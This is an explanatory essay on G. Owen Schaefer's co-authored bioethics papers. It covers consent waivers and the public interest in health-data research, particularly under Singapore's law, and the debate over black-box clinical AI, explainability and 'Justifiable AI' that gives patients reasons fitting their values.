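# G. Owen Schaefer on the ethics of artificial intelligence in healthcare

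## Consent and the public interest in health data, 2018 to 2021

G. Owen Schaefer is a philosopher who works on the ethics of new biomedical technologies. He is an assistant professor at the Centre for Biomedical Ethics of the National University of Singapore (NUS). His staff page at the NUS Yong Loo Lin School of Medicine lists a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and fellowships at the bioethics department of the US National Institutes of Health and at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. He has also written on gene editing, human enhancement, vaccine allocation and in vitro meat.

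Schaefer wrote his papers on health data and AI with co-authors, and the positions in them are shared. Often a co-author took the lead. For example, Angela Ballantyne, a bioethicist at the University of Otago and NUS, conceived their 2020 paper on the public interest and wrote its first draft.

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that clinicians use to diagnose, predict or recommend treatment for patients. Developers typically train a model on many past cases with known outcomes, adjusting it until its output matches those outcomes, rather than writing out rules for distinguishing a tumour from a harmless shadow. A model trained on too few patients, or on patients unlike those it is later used for, will often be wrong about the new patients. Developers therefore want very large sets of records, which describe people who came to a hospital for treatment and not to take part in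 research.

Between 2018 and 2021, Schaefer wrote about whose permission researchers need to use health records, a question that arises before any model exists. His later papers took up a problem with the models themselves. Many are black boxes, meaning that nobody, including their makers, can explain how the inputs produced a given output. This is hard to reconcile with shared decision-making, the norm that doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on the medical facts and the patient's values. The doctor has to explain the options and their likely effects, and the patient has to say which of those effects matter, but a bare recommendation from a machine gives them little to discuss.

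### A duty to share health data

Secondary use, meaning research outside what the patient originally agreed to, usually requires consent if the records identify people. In many countries, a review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, may grant a consent waiver, which lets researchers use data or tissue without asking each person. The board normally has to find that asking would be impractical and that the study poses minimal risk.

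Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, proposed to drop the requirement of impracticality. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have a moral duty to take part in health research.
2. Nobody may enforce that duty by invading a person's body or exposing them to serious harm, as forced enrolment in a drug trial would.
3. Secondary research on health records does neither, provided the data are secure.
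4. Review boards may therefore waive consent for such research, even when researchers could easily have asked.

The 2018 paper reports three grounds that other writers have offered for the first premise: a duty to rescue people at small cost to oneself, fairness to the past research subjects whose contributions we benefit from, and a civic duty to sustain public goods. It does not defend the premise or choose among these grounds, although Schaefer had argued for a duty to take part in research in 2009, with Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer. The 2018 argument is therefore conditional on the premise, and it gives people who regard taking part in research as an act of generosity no reason to change their minds.

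The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Ballantyne and Schaefer accept that patients lose some control over their information, but hold that this loss "does not directly affect any individual's personal experiences or life course". That is true of most patients most of the time but less true after a data breach, so they make enforcement depend on strict security, de-identification as far as the study allows, and penalties for researchers who break confidentiality. They also want notices when patients enrol with a health service, published minutes of board decisions, including refusals, and a searchable register of approved studies.

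They limit the proposal to public-sector records, which they treat as a public resource because the records cover nearly everyone, help answer questions of public importance and cost public money to collect. They would replace the impracticality test with a stricter test of public good. Sponsors could not censor publication, and nobody could patent or commercialise the results. That last condition would exclude much of clinical AI, which companies build to sell.

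The 2018 proposal to drop the impracticality test would change little for very large studies, which already pass it because nobody can track down a million patients. The test obstructs small and medium projects on niche datasets, where contacting everyone is possible but slow and expensive. Among AI developers, the proposal would therefore matter most to those working with small datasets, such as data from a rare-disease clinic with a few hundred patients.

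Ballantyne and Schaefer respond to Inmaculada de Melo-Martín's objection that millions of Americans get little or nothing from biomedical research, so fairness cannot oblige them to contribute to it. They argue that almost everyone has benefited from vaccines and clean water, that people owe jury duty regardless of how much the courts have done for them, and that research without data from poor patients will serve those patients badly. They add that people who receive more care also generate more data, which makes contribution roughly proportional to benefit. This last reply is the weakest because, as they partly concede, using a health service a lot is not the same as gaining a lot from it.

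Ballantyne and Schaefer rate the objection about trust as the most serious. The British government's care.data scheme, which opened clinical records more widely to researchers, collapsed after a public backlash. Patients who fear a similar scheme might avoid doctors or refuse to take part in other studies. Ballantyne and Schaefer respond that a legislature should make the change after open debate, because broad public support has to make up for the missing individual consent.

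### Public interest as the ground for a waiver

In *Public interest in health data research* (2020), Ballantyne and Schaefer turn from patients' obligations to what a study must offer. They start with the inconsistent terms in guidelines, which variously require that a waiver of consent serve the "public interest", the "public benefit", the "public good" or "social value". The guidelines rarely define the term they use, and some use several in one document. Members of New Zealand review boards told interviewers that approving waivers left "a bad taste in your mouth".

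Their case for "public interest" starts from the role of consent. A patient's consent makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, and the patient may give or withhold it for any reason, even a dislike of needles. When nobody asks the patient, the board's judgment has to make the research permissible instead. The board has to weigh what is at stake for everyone the study affects, rather than act on one person's preferences, so it needs a concept broad enough to cover all of those interests. The other usual conditions, such as minimal risk, give no positive reason to do the research.

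Each alternative to "public interest" has a drawback. Economists already use "public good" for things that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not deplete, which does not describe health data with controlled access. All research must have "social value", so that term cannot distinguish the studies that merit a waiver of consent. "Public benefit" covers gains in welfare but not fairness. Ballantyne and Schaefer think a study could justify a waiver by narrowing the gap between rich and poor, even if it barely lengthened average life.

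The "public interest" covers welfare, justice and rights, as well as any harm a study does. Privacy is itself a public interest, so every consent waiver involves a loss that the research must outweigh. The interests of anyone, anywhere, can count, even if not everybody shares them. A rare-disease study might need comparison data from thousands of healthy people who gain nothing from it, and a board could still approve it. The board must also consider people the study could hurt without using their data, such as future patients whom insurers turn away because they share a trait the research has linked to illness.

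The later paper treats the loss of control, which the 2018 paper called relatively minimal, as an "intrinsic privacy violation" that needs a positive justification. It also restores impracticality to the ordinary conditions for a waiver.

Grewal and Newson (2021), two scholars at the University of Sydney, objected in *The perils of a broad approach to public interest in health data research*. They point out that privacy law treats information privacy as a means for people to control their personal information, so consent can be set aside only in special circumstances. They argue that a concept of public interest without limits becomes a catch-all that lacks clear focus. They recommend first analysing what "public interest" means in law, then using that analysis to develop a narrower concept.

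Ballantyne and Schaefer replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* with *In defence of a broad approach to public interest* (2021). They agreed that boards still lack a workable framework but argued that it should rest on the broad concept of public interest. This concept, they said, lets regulation adapt, and guidelines under Australia's Privacy Act already reflect it. They also said it was unclear which parts of their account Grewal and Newson would remove.

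That last point is fair, but it does not resolve the complaint, which is mainly that the concept is hard to use. Telling board members to consider welfare, justice, rights and privacy for all of humanity does not tell them how to decide, and the original paper acknowledged that they are unlikely to have the training. The broad concept needs to be supplemented with a usable test. Schaefer had already published an attempt at one, with other colleagues, in March 2020.

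### The test in Singapore's law

Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act dates from 2015, and Singapore Statutes Online's *Human Biomedical Research Act 2015* gives 1 November 2017 as the day its schedule on waivers took effect. Lam, in *Human Biomedical Research Bill Second Reading*, listed the conditions for parliament as Minister of State for Health:

- researchers could not practicably do the study without a waiver;
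- using the identifiable material or information involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver will not otherwise harm the rights and welfare of the person concerned;
- the research "would reasonably be considered to contribute to the greater public good".

The schedule, as Legal Wires quotes it, also requires for a waiver that seeking consent would take disproportionate effort and resources. Singapore's law therefore differs greatly from the 2018 proposal, and Lam told parliament that the combined conditions would make waivers the exception.

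The last condition drew immediate criticism. In *Debate on Human Biomedical Research Bill*, an opposition speech, Singh complained of "extraordinarily wide powers" for the chairman of a review board and predicted that only a court could say what "greater public good" meant. Sabanayagam, writing for fellow doctors, reported that the Act's rules on consent and de-identification had caused researchers significant confusion and delay.

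Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, tried to give boards a firmer definition of the public interest. They report that the Ministry of Health told stakeholders that secondary research, as then practised, would not routinely meet the condition. The word "greater" in the condition requires more than the social value that all research must have. On their definition, a study contributes to the public interest if it can be expected to substantially advance the health-related interests of some group that is, or ought to be, of particular concern to the society in question. They include "ought to be" to cover people whom the majority neglects, and give the Roma in Europe as an example.

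This concept is narrower than the one Ballantyne and Schaefer defended two months later. It confines the gains to health-related interests (though it counts fair distribution among them), ties them to a particular society, and leaves privacy to be weighed separately. Grewal and Newson wanted a narrower concept drawn from law, while Schaefer and his colleagues based a fairly narrow one on the practical needs of review boards.

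They consider letting applicants simply argue their case, which is roughly the ministry's approach, and see three problems. Boards would disagree with one another, researchers would exaggerate, and hardly anyone can predict the impact of a study before it is done. They suggest that boards instead look at features they can check, and give five examples: whether the study addresses an official health priority, how robust its science is, whether publications and data will be open, whether the findings will stay free of patents and restrictive copyright, and how directly the results bear on practice. They do not defend each example.

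### An illustration: training a model on old scans

In an invented example, a Singapore hospital wants to train a model to detect early lung cancer. It has 40,000 chest scans from 2018 to 2020 and does not want to contact the patients.

The board would first rule out every justification for the use other than the public interest. The hospital does not plan to seek consent. Removing names before the work starts would reduce the legal burden, but the hospital needs to know who each patient is to link their scan to their later biopsy result. The patients themselves will not benefit from a model built years after their scans.

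Next come the Act's other conditions. With 40,000 people, some of whom have moved or died, asking everyone is plainly impracticable. The risk is minimal if the scans stay on the hospital's own servers and staff delete the identifiers after linking. On the greater public good, SingHealth, one of the country's public hospital groups, requires applicants to write out a justification when the identifiable data date from after 1 November 2017, as these do. The five features would give the board this to work with:

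| Feature | What the hospital can show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Health priority | Lung cancer is on the ministry's list | For |
| Scientific robustness | Large sample, outcomes confirmed by biopsy, but no test on another hospital's patients | Mixed |
| Open access | It will publish the results freely but keep the scans private | Mixed |
| No patents or restrictive copyright | A partner company will own the model | Against |
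| Relevance to practice | A clinical trial will follow if the model performs well | For |

Schaefer and colleagues say that no formula could turn this table into a decision. The ownership row shows how far the position had moved. Under the 2018 paper's minimum requirements, the company's ownership would rule out the application. In 2020, Schaefer and colleagues treat it only as weakening the case, and they accept that patents can serve the public by funding research that would not otherwise happen. A sensible board might make approval conditional on testing the model on a second hospital's scans and renegotiating the licence so that public clinics can use the model cheaply.

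Another board might refuse. To narrow such differences, Schaefer and colleagues want the full board to hear early applications, since an expedited review might leave the decision to one or two members. They also want strong lay representation, because a radiologist has no special insight into what the public values. The board should give the hospital its reasons, publish reasons in aggregate, and build up precedents from past cases. Schaefer and colleagues also cite a British exercise that sends identical applications to several committees and compares their decisions. The committees were substantially inconsistent even on better-defined questions, but became less so over time as they learned how much their decisions differed from those of others. That is a decent reason to expect improvement, but it also suggests that boards may apply a phrase as loose as "greater public good" inconsistently.

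### The 2019 framework for big data

A waiver is only one of the decisions that hospitals and researchers face when they use large datasets. Xafis, Schaefer and ten colleagues wrote a more general guide, *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* (2019), because two standard protections were becoming less effective. Patients cannot give informed consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Removing names protects people less once someone can combine datasets, because an outsider may match a record to a person, learn that a person belongs to a group such as a cancer registry, or infer a fact about them with high confidence.

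The framework has sixteen values. Nine concern the outcome of a decision: harm minimisation, integrity, justice, liberty or autonomy, privacy, proportionality, public benefit, solidarity and stewardship. The other seven concern how people reach it: accountability, consistency, engagement, reasonableness, reflexivity, transparency and trustworthiness. All start with equal weight. Decision-makers then work through six steps:

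1. State the ethical problem.
2. Pick out the values that bear on it.
3. List the possible actions.
4. Weigh the actions against the values, in context.
5. Choose the best supported action, and consider how one's own position and interests have influenced the choice.
6. Explain the decision openly to everyone concerned.

A companion paper, *Openness in Big Data and Data Repositories* by Vicki Xafis and Markus Labude, applies the steps to a researcher, Dr A, whose journal wants him to deposit data on individual participants, though he never asked their permission. Depositing everything could bring the most public benefit, but it also carries the highest risk that someone will identify a participant. Supplying only aggregated figures would respect the participants' trust, but other scientists could not then check his work. He could also contact the participants again and explain. If he follows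 the steps, he will find it hard to overlook any of these considerations, but he must still decide which value should take priority. Xafis and colleagues say the same of the framework in general.

The framework treats AI mainly as a user of data, a technology that "can only advance with the use of big data". Another companion paper covers AI-assisted decision-making, and the main text refers to it when discussing the worry that firms selling health products could use shared data to pressure people into buying. None of the sixteen values is specific to AI. In *An ethical code for collecting, using and transferring sensitive health data*, Lysaght, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the list of values as the starting point for a code they drew up with a panel of 28 researchers, regulators, patient advocates and other stakeholders in Singapore.

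### What Singaporeans would accept

Both the waiver test and the framework depend on public support. *Trust and Trade-Offs in Sharing Data for Precision Medicine* (Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2021), which Schaefer co-authored, measured that support in Singapore. Precision medicine tailors care to a patient's genes, history and circumstances, and Singapore had launched a ten-year national programme in 2020. Interviewers visited a representative sample of households and surveyed 1,000 citizens and permanent residents, with extra Malay and Indian households so that the results would represent minorities. The team estimated the response rate at between 32 and 43 percent.

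When asked directly, 64 percent of respondents were willing to share de-identified data for board-approved research without consenting to each study. Of the rest, 60 percent said they wanted control at all times and 35 percent distrusted the research process.

The main part of the survey was a conjoint analysis, a method for inferring what people care about from their choices between packages. Respondents repeatedly compared three data-sharing arrangements that differed in who would use the data, for what purpose, how sensitive the data were and what kind of consent applied. Lysaght and colleagues used the answers to estimate the share of people who would accept a given arrangement. The ranges below are for de-identified data and cover the different consent models and data types.

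| User of the data | Health research | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 76–88% | 62–76% |
| Hospitals | 71–85% | 52–74% |
| Universities and research institutes | 48–66% | 33–51% |
| Pharmaceutical and biotech companies | 31–49% | 20–35% |
| Private insurers | 14–27% | 9–18% |

Commercial uses were unpopular regardless of the user. Even for government agencies, 62 percent found them unacceptable, and for insurers 98 percent did. The hospital with the lung scans is among the users people accept most readily when it acts alone, but it could lose much of that goodwill by working with its corporate partner.

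Who uses the data accounted for 39.5 percent of the influence on people's choices, the purpose for 28.5 percent, sensitivity for 19.5 percent and consent for 12.6 percent. The researchers conclude that expensive consent systems may do little for public acceptance. But participants could choose only between consent for every study, consent for some studies and a single consent for all of them, so the results don't quite show support for waiving consent. Scores of this kind also depend on how far apart the best and worst options are, so including private insurers raised the score for users, while leaving out "no consent" probably lowered the score for consent. Even within that narrow range, one-time consent was significantly less acceptable than the alternatives in every scenario. The pandemic may also have raised the government's figures, since the team did its interviews while trust in the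 state was unusually high.

The focus groups that preceded the survey give a better idea of how people feel about not being asked. *Who is watching the watchdog?* (Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2020) reports on discussions with 62 Singaporeans in 2019, after thieves had taken 1.6 million patient records from SingHealth. The research team included both Schaefer and his critic Newson. Participants brought up the "greater good" without prompting and broadly supported sharing data with universities and hospitals. But many expected researchers to notify them or ask first, and some insisted on consent for any use.

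## What a patient is owed when an AI recommends a treatment, 2024

The papers on consent dealt with what goes into a model, but by 2024 Schaefer was writing about a model's output and the patient who has to act on it. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) build their argument around an invented case called Chemo. Anantharaman Muralidharan, the first author, is a colleague of Schaefer's at NUS, and Julian Savulescu is a philosopher with posts in Singapore and Oxford.

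Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to see the birth of her granddaughter, about six months away. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but his algorithm recommends palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to hold back the disease. The algorithm is a black box, so Bob cannot tell Alice why it recommends this. He can only say that, according to studies, it gets better results on average than unaided doctors. He recommends palliative care on that basis.

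Alice needs to know whether palliative care is right for her, given what she wants. Muralidharan and his co-authors argue that even a full account of how the algorithm works would usually not tell her this. They therefore think the usual complaint about such systems, that they lack transparency, is at best incomplete.

### Three senses of justification

The argument depends on distinguishing three meanings of "justification." Someone has epistemic justification for a belief if they formed it in a reliable way or have good evidence for it. The paper grants that Bob's studies may well justify his belief that the algorithm is accurate.

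A decision is normatively justified when it meets some standard. The standard here is the patient's own values, so a treatment is justified to the degree that it fits them. If every option is bad, the right one is whichever fits those values best.

Interpersonal justification means giving another person reasons, which need not include new evidence. A doctor may connect facts the patient already knows to things she already cares about, so that she sees why those facts favour a treatment. In the paper's terms, a decision is justifiable to a patient if it fits her values and she can see that it does. This definition combines the normative and interpersonal senses of justification.

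Muralidharan and colleagues derive both requirements from shared decision-making. They base the need for fit partly on what it means to benefit someone. They imagine two equally ill patients, Hal and Sal, who have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them six more months but cause a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs, while Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months. Chemotherapy plausibly makes Sal better off and Hal worse off, though the medical facts are the same.

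Patients need to see how a treatment fits their values mainly because of autonomy. Suppose a doctor asks a patient to trust that a treatment is best for her because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. He is right, and she is justified in believing him because she knows how well he knows her. The authors still find this "objectionably authoritarian", because the doctor has set himself up as the one who decides what happens to her body. She is relying on his judgment when she should be able to use her own. To avoid this, he has to explain how the treatment serves her values, or at least give her what she needs to work this out herself.

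The doctor in the example neither explains his choice nor gives the patient one, so the example combines two separate failings. If he had offered to explain and told her the decision was hers, and she had chosen to take his word for it, little paternalism would remain. The case therefore supports a right to reasons more than a requirement that every patient understand them.

### Alice and the black box

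Bob's algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well they live. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. In an invented example, chemotherapy might give Alice seven months at a quality of 0.4, and palliative care four months at 0.75. Chemotherapy would then yield about 0.23 QALYs (7/12 × 0.4), and palliative care 0.25 (4/12 × 0.75). The algorithm would therefore recommend palliative care, and Alice would die two months before the birth.

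Bob does not know that the algorithm did this sum. If he did, he could overrule it because its goal conflicts with Alice's. The algorithm's makers trained it on past cases that experts had labelled with the correct treatment, and later tests showed that its recommendations usually maximise QALYs, but nobody knows what it computes along the way. It may be responding to signs that chemotherapy would cause Alice severe pain, which she might not be willing to bear, or that chemotherapy would not keep her alive for six months. In either case, palliative care might suit her after all.

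Knowing what the system aims for does not tell Bob whether to follow it. If he ignores it, he gives up a tool that could have helped. If he reflexively defers to it or overrules it, he risks imposing a choice on Alice that neither of them has been able to assess, which the authors call machine paternalism.

Their real-world example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted chemotherapy regimens into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review in the *Singapore Medical Journal*, reports that Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life. That would have suited Alice better than Hal. The review holds that doctors need only understand a system's goals and discuss them with the patient. But by the argument about Alice, knowing the goal doesn't explain why the system made a particular recommendation.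 The review describes Watson as in use, but it is better read as a historical example, since IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell much of its Watson Health business.

### Asking for her preferences first

A natural remedy is to give the algorithm Alice's preferences. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall proposed this in 2019, calling it value-flexible AI. Such a system collects patients' preferences over possible outcomes and looks for the treatment that best matches them.

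Alice might fill in a form about how she weighs length of life against comfort. Her answer would mislead the system, because she does not value each extra month equally. A fifth month is worth little to her without a sixth, which is worth a great deal. The form could include a question about births, but it would then also need questions about weddings, reconciliations and unfinished books. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a form long enough to capture everything would be impractical and unpleasant, while a standard form would miss whatever is unusual about a patient. Preferences can also change overnight, for example if a patient who has refused chemotherapy learns that her daughter is pregnant.

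The practical half of this objection is weaker now, because Alice can type one sentence about her granddaughter into a language model, which makes long forms less necessary. The other half still holds, because even if the system took her wish into account and got the answer right, she would receive only a recommendation and have to trust that it fitted her, much like the patient whose doctor has known her for thirty years.

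### Explaining the recommendation

Another remedy is transparency, which the paper divides into two kinds. Interpretable AI, such as a small decision tree or an equation that adds up weighted factors, is simple enough that anyone with the training can see from its structure how it decides. Explainable AI keeps the black box and adds a second model that reproduces, with high accuracy, how the black box reached a particular output. This explanation applies only to the patient in question and others much like her, whereas the structure of an interpretable system shows how it would handle any patient.

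LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a well-known method of the explainable type. It makes many slightly altered copies of Alice's record, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real Alice:

score for palliative care ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item on her record, such as her age or a blood reading, and each b measures how strongly that item pushed the score up or down. The equation holds only for patients whose records are close to Alice's. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but doesn't follow the rest of it. They also doubt that such equations reveal what happens inside the black box. The 2024 paper avoids that dispute by counting a system as explainable only if its explanation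 is faithful to how it works, and examines whether a faithful explanation would be enough.

An explanation of the result would not be enough for Alice. Bob might learn that her age and liver readings weighed heavily in it, but he would still not know whether she would accept six months of nausea.

In a starker example, Hal learns from LIME that the system recommended palliative care for him largely because he plays badminton. In the training data, palliative care often maximised QALYs for badminton players. Hal cannot tell whether badminton is a good proxy for something that matters or reflects a bias in the data, perhaps because the researchers overrated the importance of sport to a good life. Palliative care is in fact better for him, and would be even if he did not play badminton. But the explanation sounds absurd, so he may reject the advice, choose chemotherapy and end up worse off.

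Now suppose another system tells Hal that chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would accept this for six extra months of life. Hal loves food and agrees that he does not want to spend his last days that way. This gives him a good reason to accept the black box's recommendation, even though the black box never used that reason. A system can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The paper concludes that learning how a system reached its recommendation is neither necessary for justification nor always sufficient for it.

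The example works partly because badminton sounds irrelevant. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, suggest that badminton might stand for an active life. Hal's doctor could take it as a prompt to ask how he likes to live, and might uncover preferences that neither of them had noticed. Two of the three people who wrote the 2024 paper therefore came to see more use in the explanation than they had allowed.

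### Justifiable AI

The system that gives Hal his good reason is a version of what the paper calls Justifiable AI, which is hypothetical and which the authors did not build or test. A black box makes the recommendation. A second AI, probably a language model, then produces one or more arguments for it, stating what a patient would have to value for the recommendation to be right. Unlike LIME, the second AI is not meant to reproduce the black box's workings.

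The model for this is an existing system that identifies birds. One part classifies a photograph as a Western Grebe, and another explains that the bird has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and red eyes. These are good reasons to call it a Western Grebe, whether or not the classifier relied on them. In the medical version, one AI would recommend a treatment and a second would give reasons for it, using medical knowledge about each treatment, the patient's history and a rough outline of her priorities. A rough outline is enough because the patient can correct it.

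In Alice's case the black box again recommends palliative care, and the second AI finds one argument for it, that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob checks that this is medically sound. Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants and that she can put up with moderate discomfort. Her reply defeats the argument, so they set the recommendation aside and she chooses chemotherapy. The paper urges researchers to develop such systems and recommends that national guidelines require at least justifiability. It leaves open whether justifiability should replace transparency or only supplement it.

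Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that many patients would feel alienated if they learned that the machine had reached its advice for a bad reason, though some might. A Kantian and a utilitarian may each think the other opposes slavery for the wrong reasons, but neither opposes it any less because of that. Muralidharan and colleagues add that a patient with good reasons to accept a treatment would be irrational to refuse it because of how a machine arrived at it. They say that withholding such irrelevant and distracting information is not paternalistic.

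That last step is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Someone has to decide that the information is irrelevant, and in the "trust me" case the authors objected to a doctor making that kind of judgment for the patient. How the system reached its advice may also affect how much trust the advice deserves. If the result depended on badminton because of a quirk in one hospital's records, doctors elsewhere should rely on the system less, even if Hal has other reasons to agree with it.

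### The reason nobody saw

Alice's case has a further difficulty, which is inferred from the example and not taken from a published critic. Alice defeats the second AI's argument, but she does not thereby defeat the recommendation. The black box may have had a sound basis that the second AI missed, such as the possibility that chemotherapy might not keep her alive until the birth. The authors raise this possibility to show why Bob cannot simply overrule a black box. They do not return to it once the second AI has given a different argument for palliative care, although nobody has ruled it out.

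Suppose 100 patients in Alice's position all receive the same recommendation. The black box bases 60 of these recommendations on the ordinary trade-off between time and comfort, and the other 40 on a pattern in the patients' records that correctly indicates chemotherapy will not give them six months. The second AI gives all 100 patients the trade-off argument, and they all reject it. The 40 whose records showed this pattern then go through chemotherapy and miss the birth anyway.

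The authors could reply that the second AI may offer several arguments and that Bob checks the medical facts. This helps if a doctor or a medical textbook would recognise the danger, but it helps less if the black box is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss. A faithful explanation might then be useful. If it showed that an unusual blood reading drove the result for those 40 patients, Bob would have a reason to reconsider how long they were likely to live. The argument against transparency is therefore stronger when patients accept a recommendation than when they reject it, because one good reason can be enough to accept advice, while dismissing it takes more than the failure of one reason.

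The three had come close to this problem two years earlier in *Three observations about justifying AI* (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2022). They point out that lithium stabilises mood, although doctors poorly understand why. Because medical knowledge has such gaps, doctors who ignore a black box whenever they lack a plausible medical justification will tend to make worse decisions. Against this, they note that doctors learn nothing from bare recommendations, and that a doctor who understands a condition can cope with unexpected circumstances in which a black box might fail. They also consider telling the patient about the disagreement and letting her choose, but note that this doesn't help with unconscious patients or in triage, and that patients are badly placed to judge a new technology.

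A simpler solution is to confine AI to medical facts. If the software estimated Alice's chance of living six months with and without chemotherapy, along with the likely side effects, she could weigh them herself, and she would see the danger that the second AI missed. The 2024 paper gives two replies to this proposal. The first is that systems such as Watson already made value-laden recommendations and that developers will probably build more of them, but this gives hospitals no reason to buy them. The second is that factual outputs may also need justifying, since somebody should understand why a forecast is right. This is plausible, but the paper leaves the details for another occasion, and a forecast that Bob cannot explain would still be more useful to Alice than a recommendation he cannot explain.

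### Who should give the reasons

In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (2025), Prince and Savulescu accepted that a good chain of reasoning can justify a recommendation regardless of what the machine did, but in their account the doctor supplies that reasoning. In one of their cases, a black box predicts that a woman has a 70 percent chance of a heart attack within three months. Her doctor connects the prediction to her jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing, and the woman weighs the advice to take beta blockers against her own priorities. No second AI is necessary here, but this doctor, unlike Bob, agrees with the machine.

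Prince and Savulescu's case of chronic pain is closer to Alice's. A woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. The black box proposes a treatment that works for 70 percent of patients, for reasons nobody can give, while her doctor prefers one he can explain but which has only a 50 percent chance of working. Prince and Savulescu would tell her all this and let her choose. They think she might reasonably prefer the explanation, after so many years without one. They also think accuracy and reliability are the only conditions that every use of black-box AI must meet, though these will rarely be enough without further reasons from the context.

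Prince and Savulescu add that a doctor's oversight can give the patient grounds to trust the process, citing *Black-box AI and patient autonomy*, a 2025 paper by Prince and James Edgar Lim. By the standards of the 2024 paper, this is only epistemic justification, which the patient in the "trust me" case already had. A conversation about her values still has to follow, and Prince and Savulescu ask for one.

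Babic and colleagues also prioritise justifying a decision over explaining what caused it. They compare this to the work of an appeal judge, who examines the reasons a trial judge gave and does not ask what actually motivated her. They allow an exception if someone produces evidence of a bribe, so even for them the true cause of a decision sometimes matters. They are sceptical about automating justification, because the facts used to train a model cannot settle which ethical principle should take priority. On that view, Bob still owes Alice reasons, but he has to work them out himself.

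## What clinicians gain from seeing an AI's reasons, 2025 to 2026

The debate about black boxes in medicine mostly concerns what doctors owe their patients. In *Critical Engagement*, which went online in December 2025, Lim and colleagues ask what doctors themselves gain from knowing why a system made a recommendation. They argue that a doctor can treat the system somewhat like a colleague who disagrees with her, judging its reasons and then keeping or changing her own view. They call this critical engagement, and they expect it to improve doctors' judgment and so their patients' health.

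Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency gives a hospital one reason to prefer a model, which the hospital must weigh against others, such as a black box's greater accuracy or speed. They do not say that doctors must use transparent systems, and they accept that developers can show a black box to be reliable and fair by checking enough of its outputs against known cases.

Lim and colleagues define a system as transparent to a clinician if some feature of it makes it practical for her, with her likely training and resources, to learn whatever about its decision-making could matter to her goals. A model that only engineers can follow is therefore not transparent to clinicians, and they ask for explanations in plain language. As in the 2024 paper, an explainable model counts as transparent only if its explanation is faithful. They take no position on whether anyone can faithfully explain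 a black box worth using. If nobody can, only interpretable models will deliver the benefits they describe.

### Three clinicians

In the first of the paper's three cases, a doctor plans to give treatment X, but a transparent model recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry genetic dispositions to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If she had followed the same advice from a black box, the patient would have done just as well, but the doctor would have learned nothing to use with the next one. Lim and colleagues also imagine a model that wrongly links a condition to ethnicity, and a doctor who catches the mistake. The explanation looks the same in both cases, so the doctor has to use her own medical knowledge to judge whether to believe it.

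Explanations can also lead to discoveries. The paper's main example involves patients in cardiac arrest whom doctors connect to a machine that circulates and oxygenates their blood. A model built to predict their outcomes linked those outcomes to creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should get the treatment, though they still need to investigate why the link holds. Such discoveries are valuable, but researchers can make them by analysing a model once, so they don't show that every doctor needs an explanation for every patient. A black box can also prompt new hypotheses. In another of the paper's examples, researchers learned from AI models' outputs that the models can identify a patient's race from X-rays when trained professionals cannot, without knowing which features of the images the models used.

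The second case replaces the transparent model with a black box that is more accurate than human doctors. The doctor still favours X, but the model recommends Y and she does not know why. If she sticks with X, she knowingly takes the option that is probably worse. If she gives Y, she acts against her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues regard this as a loss of integrity, by which they mean loyalty to one's own convictions, and borrow Bernard Williams's idea that people become alienated from actions they cannot endorse. She might also invent an explanation, deceiving both herself and her patient.

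The integrity argument is the paper's weakest. Doctors regularly act on a specialist's opinion that they could not have reached themselves, and few would call that a betrayal of their convictions. A doctor who believes the evidence for the model's accuracy can also follow the model out of conviction. Without an explanation, she does lose the chance to learn from her disagreement with the model, which is a better reason to want one.

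In the third case, a patient arrives with difficulty breathing, and a nurse has a hunch that the cause is cardiac arrest rather than, for example, asthma. An AI gives the same diagnosis and points to a particular breathing pattern. The nurse can now act with more confidence, explain the decision, and watch for the same pattern in future patients.

Agreement also carries a risk. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss "false confirmation", in which a clinician and an AI are both wrong and their agreement makes the clinician surer of the mistake. A transparent model might help the nurse notice that its reason is poor. But people tend to be lenient towards arguments for what they already believe, as Lim and colleagues themselves point out, so an explanation could also strengthen a bad hunch.

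### The hired rhetorician

Critical engagement requires reasons, but they may not have to be the model's own. Schaefer had co-written the proposal for Justifiable AI, in which a second system supplies reasons that the first may never have used. Lim and colleagues agree that such reasons could sometimes promote critical engagement, but doubt that this would work well in practice.

They first point out that people are bad at telling sound arguments from subtly flawed ones, especially under the stress of illness. A doctor who works out her own justification for a black box's advice may be rationalising in good faith. This is also a problem for Prince and Savulescu, who rely on the doctor to supply the reasoning. A language model can also make mistakes, and the paper cites studies of GPT-4's weak logic.

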